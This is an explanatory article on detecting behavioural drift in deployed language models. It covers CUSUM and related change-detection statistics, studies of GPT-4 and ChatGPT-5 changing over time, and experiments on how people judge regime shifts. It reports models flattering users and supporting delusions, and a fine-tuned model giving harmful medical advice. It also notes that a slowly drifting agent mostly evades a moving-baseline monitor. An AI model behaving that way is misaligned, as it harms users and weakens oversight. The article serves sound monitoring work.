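# Detecting behavioral drift in deployed AI systems: human monitors and statistical detectors

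## What counts as drift, and why it is hard to see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Most people and businesses reach one over the internet, through a chat product such as ChatGPT or an API, the interface by which other software sends requests to the model. The company that runs the model can change it at any time, often under the same name. Customers who built a product on the old behavior, and researchers or regulators who tested it, need to know whether the system still behaves as it did. A few replies are not enough to tell, because an LLM's replies vary even when the model has not changed.

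Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how a deployed system tends to respond to the same kind of input, whatever the cause. Some authors define it more narrowly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for managing model updates, reserves the term for unintended changes that can violate an application's requirements. The wider definition suits a monitor better because an outsider can observe a change but not the intention behind it.

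### Behavior as a distribution

For any prompt, an LLM has a range of possible replies, each with some probability. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) models the reply at time $t$ as a random draw from a distribution $Q_t$, which depends on the prompt and the interaction so far. $Q_t$ also depends on the model and the components around it, such as the rule for picking words and any system that looks up documents. Drift is a lasting change in $Q_t$. One strange reply is weak evidence of drift, because the old distribution may have occasionally produced such replies too.

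Nobody can compare two such distributions in full, so a monitor reduces each interaction to a score, such as whether the model refused or whether its code ran. The scores follow one distribution during a reference period, called the baseline, and another after some unknown moment, called the change point. The choice of score limits what the monitor can find. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an LLM system should answer and when it should hand over to a person, uses the probability that two successive versions treat the same request differently, for instance because the newer version answers where the older one abstained. A value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, since an update may improve the system. The statistic also does not detect a change in what an answer contains if the system still answers.

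### Four causes

The most obvious cause is new weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that replaces them is serving a different model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has offered the API name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Of the nine providers they examined, only two published a central list showing which dated version each such name currently points to.

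A model's behavior can also change when its weights stay the same but the serving software or hardware changes. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open models on the same type of chip with the same settings, and changed only the inference engine, the program that executes the model. One small reasoning model's score on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the engine. This was the largest gap between best and worst engine; the median across 20 combinations of model and benchmark was a little over 3 points. Serving faults can also degrade responses, as they did with Claude in 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests.

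A model's behavior can also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message, and more broadly on its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held the same kinds of troubled conversation with GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and through the API name that OpenAI provides for testing the website's model. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, and the website version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. The harness is the most obvious explanation, but the team could not see inside either product and lists differences in fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and safety filters as other possibilities.

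Kaplan (2026) provides a cleaner case in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, because the experiment controlled the weights. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it new medical questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, 2% of its answers were harmful. With the same weights but reasoning switched off, 42% were harmful. Operators do switch reasoning off or shorten it to save time and money.

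The last cause is a changed mix of users, which moves the averages even though the model is the same. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of personal conversations and 2% of work conversations. If personal conversations grow from half of the traffic to 70%, the overall rate of flattery rises from 6% to 7.6%. Such a shift is realistic. Kirgis and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis from September 2025 in which 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, a share that had risen quickly over the year. Under the definition above, this is not drift, because the model responds to each kind of input as it did before. The shift affects monitoring of live traffic but not tests that put fixed questions to the model. Xie includes shifts in prompts and user populations among the things worth monitoring. That is reasonable because users meet more flattery whatever the cause, but retraining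 or rolling back the model would be the wrong fix.

### Why an unchanged system varies

An LLM generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

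In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which researchers asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds as it adds decimal numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, can alter that order. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the model picks,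 and the rest of the reply follows from that word. When the researchers installed code that keeps the order of addition the same, all 1,000 replies were identical. The code also slowed the model. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two remedies for variation in a model's outputs. Fixing the random number generator's seed addresses variation from sampling, but addressing the effect of server load requires changing the serving code, which customers of a commercial API cannot do.

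The choice of test questions also adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because the standard deviation of such a score is 5. On a well-known set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores around 50% need to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant, if the analyst treats the scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A drift monitor can get this gain with little effort by asking the system the same questions before and after. The result then holds for those questions, and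 how well it generalizes depends on how well they were chosen.

A person or an AI must also score the answers. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants rate the strength of eight behaviors in each reply, and their ratings correlated at only 0.41. Each assistant agreed more closely with an AI grader than with the other assistant. The reliability of the scores depends largely on how hard the judgment is. Kaplan, who had an AI scorer sort replies into a few plain categories, traced only 2 to 16% of the variability to the scorer and most of the rest to the randomness of the tested models. A constant bias in the scorer does little harm, because it cancels out when earlier scores are compared with later ones.

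Kaplan also measured the total variation by having each model answer every question twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, even though nothing had changed. Results for one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which repeating questions on a single server would not reveal. On the resource and influence questions, the smallest drift the test would detect four times out of five was roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

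### False alarms, misses and delay

A monitor has to decide when a difference is too large to be noise, and it can mistake noise for drift or overlook real drift. Suppose someone sends the same 100 borderline requests to a model every day. In the baseline period, the model refuses each request with a probability of 10%, so about 10 refusals a day are normal. Then an update raises the probability to 15%. The monitor raises an alarm on any day when the number of refusals reaches a threshold. An alarm before the update is a false alarm, and the time from the update to the next alarm is the detection delay. If engineers repair the fault before that alarm, the monitor has missed it. The following comparison of two thresholds assumes that the model's answers are independent.

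| Refusals needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay | Chance of missing a fault that lasts five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 days | 2.3 days | 6% |
| 20 | about 500 days | 9.4 days | 57% |

The lower threshold produces a false alarm about once a month, and staff soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The higher one rarely raises a false alarm but misses more than half of the five-day faults. There are better rules, such as the cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which adds up evidence from day to day, but with any rule, fewer false alarms mean slower detection.

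Four kinds of monitor are used to detect drift. Users are the most numerous and have the most realistic tasks, but few keep a record of how the model answered last month. Expert staff at the company try the model by hand and can notice faults that nobody thought to define. Periodic evaluations (evals) are fixed sets of tasks on which the company or an outsider scores the model, usually before a release. Continuous statistical detectors apply a rule like the one above to a steady stream of scores. Only the detectors have a known false-alarm rate, and it holds only for the chosen score and only while the baseline is sound.

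### From GPT-4 in 2023 to ChatGPT-5

The question became public in mid-2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. On opinion polls, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between versions. The researchers also asked each version the same questions twice, and the March version gave different answers 2.8% of the time and the June version 7.0%. This comparison makes the opinion result convincing because it shows how much of the 27% could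 be noise.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behavior is not a loss of ability. They were responding to journalists who had asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, they argued, and the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring an ability out or suppress it. Tests of the model's code supported their argument. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, and once Chen and colleagues removed them, the success rate had risen from 52% to 70%.

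The prime number results are harder to interpret. The first version of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could reliably tell them apart. The revised study also includes composites, yet the March model still scores 84%. This is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no small factors, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, more than half of which are even and easy to rule out. The June model had largely stopped working through the steps the prompt asked for, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. That change is drift, but it is poor evidence that the model lost ability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI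 Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The distinction is less comforting to customers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a workflow built on the old behavior still breaks. They also reported a popular explanation for the complaints that involved no change at all, which is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. If so, many of the complaints were false alarms that happened to coincide with a real change.

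The problem persists in newer models. Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT-5 model behind one API name in mid-August 2025 and again in early October. In each round, an AI-simulated user opened 14 conversations on topics such as conspiracies and manic ideas. An AI grader marked harmful behavior, such as flattery or support for a delusion, and helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting help. Harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior about ten to one in August, but in October helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a ratio of similar size. Fourteen conversations make a small sample, but a change that large is hard to explain as noise. A change in the test itself is also unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-4o stayed about the same across both rounds. The tests cannot show what OpenAI changed. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name points to whichever version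 ChatGPT currently uses, so new weights are one possible explanation.

Drift can also be much smaller. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise a year later. One model was still available under its old identifier. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk by about a fifth, a statistically significant change.

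Neither comparison shows when the change happened. About seven weeks passed between the two ChatGPT-5 tests and a year between Facchini's, and the change could have happened on any day in between. Detecting a change within days requires ongoing measurements and a rule for deciding when they have shifted.

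## The cumulative-sum rule and the limit on detection speed

Statisticians have worked on such rules since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart designed charts to spot faults on production lines. The general problem, called quickest change detection, is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change point while keeping false alarms rare.

A detection rule is judged by its detection delay and its average run length, which is the mean number of observations between false alarms while nothing has changed. A rule that alarms constantly has no delay but is useless, so theorists fix the average run length and look for the rule with the smallest delay. A false alarm can still come much sooner than the average. If the average run length is 100,000 responses, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 is about 10%.

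Shewhart's chart compares the latest measurement with fixed limits and ignores everything before it. The alarm on daily refusal counts in the previous section worked this way. If the alarm is set at 20 refusals, three consecutive days with 18 refusals don't trigger it, even though an unchanged model would produce such a run only about once in a million tries. A better rule carries evidence over from one observation to the next.

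### Page's rule, step by step

The evidence in one observation is its likelihood ratio: the probability of that observation under the new behavior, divided by its probability under the old. Suppose a monitor sends a model one borderline request an hour. In the baseline, the model refuses 10% of the time, and the monitor should detect a rise to 40%. A refusal is four times as likely after the change as before it, so its ratio is 4. An answer has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each refusal then adds log 4 = 1.39 to the evidence for a change, and each answer subtracts 0.41. (All logarithms here are natural.)

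In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of this evidence that never falls below zero. This is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM. Writing $f_0$ for the old distribution, $f_1$ for the new one and $x_t$ for the observation at time $t$, the total starts at $W_0 = 0$ and follows

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right).$$

The rule raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Here are ten hours of the example with $h = 3$. The refusal rate rises after the sixth hour.

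| Hour | Reply | Evidence added | Total $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | refusal | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | answer | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | answer | −0.41 | 0.58 |
| 5 | answer | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| 6 | answer | −0.41 | 0 |
| 7 | refusal | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 8 | answer | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 9 | refusal | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 10 | refusal | +1.39 | 3.75 (alarm) |

The refusal in hour 2 was chance, and four answers cancelled its effect on the total. Without the restart at zero, months of normal replies would build up a large negative total, which the evidence after a change would first have to offset. The restart also helps with diagnosis. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in their tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* that the rule is equivalent to testing every possible change point and keeping the one that fits best. The last time the total was zero is therefore an estimate of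 when the change happened, which engineers can compare with their release log.

With $h = 3$, this monitor would raise a false alarm about every 190 hours, or eight days. A real monitor would use a higher threshold. In the previous section's example, the daily count with the higher threshold took 9.4 days on average to detect the change. A CUSUM that updates after every reply takes a little over four days at the same false-alarm rate.

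### What the optimality theorems assume

The detection delay depends on when the change comes and on what the monitor happened to observe just before it. Several reasonable measures summarize this delay as one number, and the best rule depends on which measure is used.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed the most cautious measure, the average delay for the worst possible change point after the worst possible run of earlier observations. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first theory of the problem to guard against the worst case. Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches one as the average run length grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any average run length, meaning that no other rule with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. The theorem assumes that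 the observations are independent, that the monitor knows both distributions, and that the change is sudden and permanent.

Albert Shiryaev had solved a different version in 1963, in which a change has a known probability of occurring at each step. The monitor can then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the change has already happened, and raise the alarm when that probability passes a limit. This gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example in which the mean of a series shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is invisible on a plot, but Shiryaev's rule detects it after about 500 further observations. However, the rule requires the probability of a change, and customers seldom know how often a provider changes its model.

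In 1985 Moshe Pollak suggested a measure of delay that is less pessimistic than Lorden's. It still takes the worst change point but averages over the observations before the change. The rules that do best on this measure add up the evidence for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM uses only the strongest. The best possible delay at a given average run length was known only in special cases until Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, characterized it for every run length and showed how to compute rules that come as close to it as desired.

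*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) offers a way to choose between the two measures. Lorden's measure assumes an opponent who watches the observations and picks the worst moment for the change, while Pollak's assumes one who cannot see them. A company that schedules updates without looking at a customer's monitor is closer to Pollak's case. The choice matters little when false alarms are rare, because CUSUM also approaches the best possible delay on Pollak's measure.

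### How long detection takes

The delay depends mainly on how different the new behavior is from the old. The standard measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the distributions before and after the change are the same, and positive otherwise. For CUSUM, it is the average amount each new observation adds to the total after the change.

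The threshold controls false alarms. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the argument. While nothing has changed, each climb from zero has a probability of at most $e^{-h}$ of reaching $h$ before the total falls back. The average run length is therefore at least $e^h$, and a threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired run length is always high enough. After a change, the total climbs to that threshold at a rate of $D$ per observation, so

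$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{D}.$$

Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests, an update raises the rate to 8%, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 responses. The divergence is 0.08 × log(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × log(0.92/0.95), or about 0.0081. The logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, and dividing it by the divergence gives a delay of about 1,400 responses. For a rise to 15%, the divergence is 0.070 and the delay is about 160 responses.

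The formula becomes accurate only as the average run length grows very large, and it is too pessimistic here. For the rise to 8%, a threshold of 11.5 would give more than 15 million responses between false alarms, far more than the operator asked for. A threshold of about 6.4 is enough. The last column below uses a closer approximation, with thresholds set just high enough to meet the operator's requirement.

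| Refusal rate rises from 5% to | Divergence | Delay by the formula | Delay by a closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0010 | 11,600 responses | 3,600 responses |
| 8% | 0.0081 | 1,400 responses | 690 responses |
| 15% | 0.070 | 160 responses | 110 responses |

CUSUM is exactly optimal, so the last column is approximately the limit on worst-case detection speed, even for a monitor that knows both rates. At 1,000 scored responses a day, a rise to 8% takes about 17 hours to detect, and a rise to 6% takes more than three and a half days.

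Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 285 responses to the delay in detecting a rise to 8%. A better score can shorten the delay by much more than that. Itkin (2026) notes in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* that doubling the divergence halves the achievable delay. A drift monitor can often increase the divergence by choosing prompts to which an altered model is likely to respond differently.

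### When the new behavior is unknown

To use CUSUM, an operator must specify the distribution after the change. Nobody knows how a model will behave after its next update, so the operator has to guess, and a wrong guess delays detection. In a monitor designed for a rise from 5% to 8%, the total tends to rise only if the true refusal rate exceeds 6.4%. If the rate rises to 6%, the alarm comes by chance, after about 5,700 responses on average, compared with 3,600 for a monitor designed for that change. If it rises to 15%, the alarm takes about 150 responses, compared with 110. It is therefore sensible to design for the smallest change worth acting on. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate requires a second CUSUM, which adds its own false alarms.

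The generalized likelihood ratio rule doesn't require a guess about the new rate. For every possible change point, it estimates the new rate from the responses since then, and it raises the alarm if the best combination of change point and rate fits the data much better than no change. Lorden proved that for a broad class of distributions, this rule's delay approaches that of a rule given the new distribution in advance. The generalized rule needs more computation and memory than CUSUM, which stores one number, because it has to keep all past observations and reconsider them at every step. A windowed version considers only recent change points, which limits the computation but makes small changes harder to detect if the window is too short. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that with a moderate false-alarm rate, a simpler rule designed for the least favorable new distribution can detect changes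 considerably faster. Betting tests and e-detectors, discussed below with audits of single traits, also avoid specifying the new behavior.

Guessing is much harder when the monitor tracks many measurements at once. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 AI-generated texts in which people had marked the hallucinations (statements the model made up). Each token came with 33 measurements, and the detectors had to find the start of a hallucination with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The delay formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that treated the measurements as independent bell curves took about 41 tokens, and adding measurements made it slower because each one added another modeling error. A neural network that learned its score from labeled examples took 11.5 tokens on average, but only counting the 24% of cases it caught. Training also requires examples of the change, and a drift monitor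 has none for a fault that has never occurred. This is a good reason to monitor a few simple scores, such as refusals, whose distribution is easy to state.

### When the baseline is an estimate

The old distribution is usually an estimate too. Suppose an operator estimates a refusal rate of 5% from 1,000 responses. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 5.7%. In that case, a monitor designed for one false alarm per 100,000 responses produces one about every 11,000. If the true rate is 4.3%, false alarms are almost 2 million responses apart. The average gap between false alarms across many such monitors is therefore very long, even though a large share of them raise far too many alarms. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that in factories, estimated limits can make early false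 alarms more likely even when the average run length goes up.

The obvious remedy is a longer baseline. With 20,000 responses, an error of one standard error in the direction that causes more false alarms still leaves nearly 60,000 responses between them. But collecting a baseline that long takes 20 days at 1,000 responses a day, and the provider may change the model during that time. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulated baselines of 25, 50 and 100 groups of measurements for a different kind of CUSUM, which tracks the ratio of two measurements. It recommends at least 100 groups when the false-alarm rate has to be guaranteed.

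Another remedy is to raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty, though this slows detection. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) resamples the baseline data many times to see how far off the estimate could be. It then sets the threshold so that the monitor in use, not just the average one, very probably meets its false-alarm target.

More data does not help if the system was already failing during the baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models track quantities such as warehouse stock through conversations of 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. A CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its baseline would have treated most of this collapse as normal. Giving the model a correct summary of the stock at every turn prevented the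 collapse. In conversations with these summaries and constant difficulty, a threshold set on GPT-4o-mini produced no false alarms in 12 conversations with that model, but 3 in 12 with Llama-3 70B. A drift monitor therefore probably needs a new baseline and a new threshold after every accepted model change, and it offers little protection while it collects the data for them.

### Dependent replies and weekly cycles

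The theorems for CUSUM assume that observations are independent, which is rarely true of live traffic. Xie points out that users adapt their prompts to earlier replies and that earlier turns in a conversation affect later ones. In an extreme case, every conversation has ten requests and the model refuses either all of them or none. The monitor then counts what is effectively one refusal ten times, and the CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 100,000 responses produces one about every 700.

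The simplest way to handle dependence between scores is to score one reply per conversation, but this discards data. Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on what came before. CUSUM extends to this case, and Tze Leung Lai proved that under certain conditions it still approaches the best possible delay. But it requires a model of the dependence, and formulas for the delay can be far off. In Itkin's data, where neighboring scores had a correlation of 0.94, the actual delay was 11.5 tokens. The formula that ignores dependence gave 5.9, and the one that corrects for it gave 126.

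It is safer to set the threshold by replaying recorded traffic from a period without changes, but this requires a long record. Şenol calculates that 12 recordings without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm probability of 22% per recording. Combining many conversations makes detection more sensitive. In Şenol's simulations, the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor of one conversation could reliably detect within 33 turns was about 50 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations reduced this to 10 points.

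Traffic also varies over the week. Suppose the model refuses 5% of requests on weekdays, when most are about work, and 8% on weekends, when users ask for other things. At 1,000 scored responses a day, the CUSUM from the example would raise an alarm on most weekends. To avoid this, a monitoring team can predict the refusal rate for each day or hour and monitor the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted rates. This needs at least several weeks of baseline data, and prediction errors look like drift. Fixed test prompts avoid the problem, apart from any effect of server load.

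### Short faults and gradual drift

The theory also assumes that a change is permanent. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the usual criteria may be unsuitable for temporary changes when an alarm is of little use after the change has ended. If a fault raises the refusal rate from 5% to 8% for 12 hours, a monitor that scores 1,000 responses a day will score only 500 during the fault. The average detection delay is 690 responses, so the monitor will probably miss the fault. For such faults, the operator should choose the threshold based on the probability of an alarm during the fault. Raising that probability requires scoring more responses or accepting more false alarms.

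A fixed baseline eventually triggers an alarm for any lasting change that is large enough, including harmless gradual drift. The common remedy is a moving baseline, which the monitor recalculates from recent observations. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both on a simulated group of five AI agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The monitor raised repeated alarms about this normal learning when it used a fixed baseline, but few when it used a baseline taken from the last 200 rounds.

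The researchers then made one agent give a useless stock phrase in up to 75% of its replies. When the agent reached that level within 10 rounds, the monitor with the moving baseline raised an alarm. When it took 800 rounds to get there, the baseline moved with the group's behavior and the monitor mostly raised no alarm, although there was a lasting drop in the other agents' accuracy. Even a sudden change is detectable only until the window has filled with new data, as Helm and colleagues prove for independent scores. CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, because it keeps only the evidence it gathered while the change was entering the window. With a fixed baseline, it also adds up legitimate changes. The researchers conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate change and still catch every slow attack.

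For behavioral drift, a fixed baseline is the better default, because a moving one eventually comes to include any lasting change. The operator can replace the fixed baseline after examining and accepting an update. A fixed baseline takes staff time, because a person has to look at each alarm and decide whether the new behavior is acceptable.

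## The urn experiments: how people judge whether a process has changed

When a detector raises an alarm, a person still has to decide whether the model has really changed, and most users judge this without any detector. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1960s. They call a change from one stable state to another a regime shift. Much of this research uses colored balls drawn from urns, because the experimenter can calculate the correct answer and compare it with what people say.

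The best-known experiments are in Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). A computer starts with a red urn, which holds mostly red balls, and draws ten balls one at a time. Before each draw, including the first, it may switch permanently to a blue urn, which holds mostly blue balls. The participant sees the balls but not the urn, and after each ball states the probability that the switch has happened.

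Two numbers describe the system that produces the balls. The switch probability $q$ is the chance of a switch before any given draw. The diagnosticity $d$ is how strongly one signal separates the old state from the new one, measured here as the share of red balls in the red urn divided by their share in the blue urn. If the red urn is 60% red and the blue urn 40% red, $d$ is 1.5 and the signals are noisy. If the shares are 90% and 10%, $d$ is 9 and the signals are precise. Because the urns mirror each other, the likelihood ratio of the blue urn to the red urn is $d$ for a blue ball and $1/d$ for a red ball.

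### The correct answer

The screen showed both numbers throughout, so participants had all the information needed to calculate the probability of a change with Shiryaev's rule. Suppose the first ball is blue. In the most stable and noisiest condition, the switch probability is 2% and the urns are 60/40. Before the ball appears, the odds of a switch are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. The blue ball multiplies them by 1.5 to give 0.031, a probability of 3%. In the least stable and most precise condition, the switch probability is 20% and the urns are 90/10. The odds start at 0.25, and the blue ball multiplies them by 9, which gives a probability of 69%.

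| Switch probability | After one blue ball, urns 60/40 | After one blue ball, urns 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |

For later balls, the calculation starts from the previous probability $p_{t-1}$ and allows for a new chance to switch:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_{t-1} + (1-p_{t-1})\,q}{(1-p_{t-1})(1-q)} \times \begin{cases} d & \text{if the ball is blue} \\ 1/d & \text{if it is red.}\end{cases}$$

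An earlier book chapter, *Understanding under- and over-reaction* (Massey and Wu, 2003), gives the example of the sequence red, blue, blue. After this sequence, the probability of a switch is 10% in the stable, noisy condition and 97% in the unstable, precise one. Someone who looked only at the balls and answered 50% both times would be 40 points too high in the first case and 47 points too low in the second.

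Massey and Wu expected people to make a milder version of this mistake, which they called system neglect. People would react mainly to the latest signals and too little to how noisy the signals are and how often change happens. The idea comes from work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on processes that don't change. Suppose a coin is biased 70% toward heads or 70% toward tails. People find 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing than 32 heads in 60, because the proportion is striking and the number of flips is easy to overlook. But the second result is slightly stronger evidence of a bias toward heads, because heads lead tails by 4 instead of 3.

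The hypothesis predicts that people lean further toward overreaction in stable, noisy conditions than in unstable, precise ones. Because this prediction is relative, it could hold even if people underreacted in every condition.

### Too little difference between conditions

Forty people at the University of Chicago took part in Study 1, and each judged 18 sequences. The urns had a diagnosticity of 1.5, 3 or 9, and the switch probability was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, giving 12 conditions. The participants had typically taken three courses in mathematics or statistics. They earned more the closer their stated probabilities were to the truth, and after each sequence they learned whether and when the switch had happened. They earned $11.62 on average, while perfect use of Bayes' rule would have earned $14.23.

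Massey and Wu measured how far people revised their estimate after seeing a blue ball. They calculated the correct revision from the person's own previous estimate, so that an earlier mistake did not count twice. In the stable, noisy condition, the median revision was 2.2 percentage points, and the correct one was 5.6. In the unstable, precise condition, people moved 11.6 points and should have moved 23.1. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. In these data, "overreaction" in stable, noisy settings therefore means only that people fell short by fewer points there.

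Even this relative pattern depends on measuring errors in points. It reverses if we measure how far people moved as a share of the correct revision, which was 50% in the unstable, precise condition and only 39% in the stable, noisy one. The choice of average matters too. When Massey and Wu used means of the same judgments instead of medians, they found overreaction in six conditions and underreaction in six. A few people who revise their estimates drastically can raise the mean without changing the median.

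Better evidence for system neglect comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the judgments. The model is Bayes' rule, except that it multiplies the switch probability by a factor α and raises the diagnosticity to a power β. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, α and β are both 1 in every condition. The last column below gives the values that people effectively used.

| Value on the screen | Fitted sensitivity | Value people acted on |
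|---|---|---|
| Switch probability 2% | α = 1.69 | 3.4% |
| Switch probability 5% | α = 1.16 | 5.8% |
| Switch probability 10% | α = 0.71 | 7.1% |
| Switch probability 20% | α = 0.50 | 10% |
| Diagnosticity 1.5 | β = 1.78 | 2.1 |
| Diagnosticity 3 | β = 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Diagnosticity 9 | β = 0.78 | 5.6 |

People treated a tenfold range of switch probabilities as if it were threefold, and a sixfold range of diagnosticity as if it were less than threefold. On a logarithmic scale, they showed about half the correct sensitivity, so Massey and Wu's description of this as much closer to complete neglect than to Bayes' rule seems too strong. The pattern was common but not universal. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, a little over three quarters of the comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

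Practice reduced the neglect a little. It was more pronounced in the first four sequences, where the fitted sensitivity to low switch probabilities was much higher than later. After that, people's behavior changed little, and the neglect persisted to the end.

### Matched answers and plain predictions

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. If the correct probability is close to 100%, nearly every error is an underestimate. The correct probability is more often that high when signals are precise and switches are common. In Study 2, Massey and Wu removed this possibility by choosing sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every condition. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 41% when the switch probability is 5% and the diagnosticity is 1.5. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives 41% when the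 switch probability is 15% and the diagnosticity is 4.

If people only made random errors, their answers would be about the same in both cases. But the 32 participants gave higher probabilities of a switch when the balls looked like one and the system made one unlikely. They overestimated most in stable, noisy conditions and underestimated most in unstable, precise ones, and 29 of the 32 showed the pattern in most comparisons. A weakness is that the researchers picked the sequences by hand. Three reds followed by three blues look like a textbook switch, and a participant might reasonably have wondered whether the stated odds were true.

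Study 3 tested whether the problem lay in having to state probabilities. Fifty students predicted the color of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for Bayes' rule. Overall, they overreacted, changing their prediction after 16.1% of balls, compared with 11.3% under Bayes' rule. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability can adjust their last estimate slightly, while people who predict a color must either keep their prediction or switch. The same person may therefore seem too cautious when estimating the probability that a model has changed and too hasty when asked for a yes or no answer.

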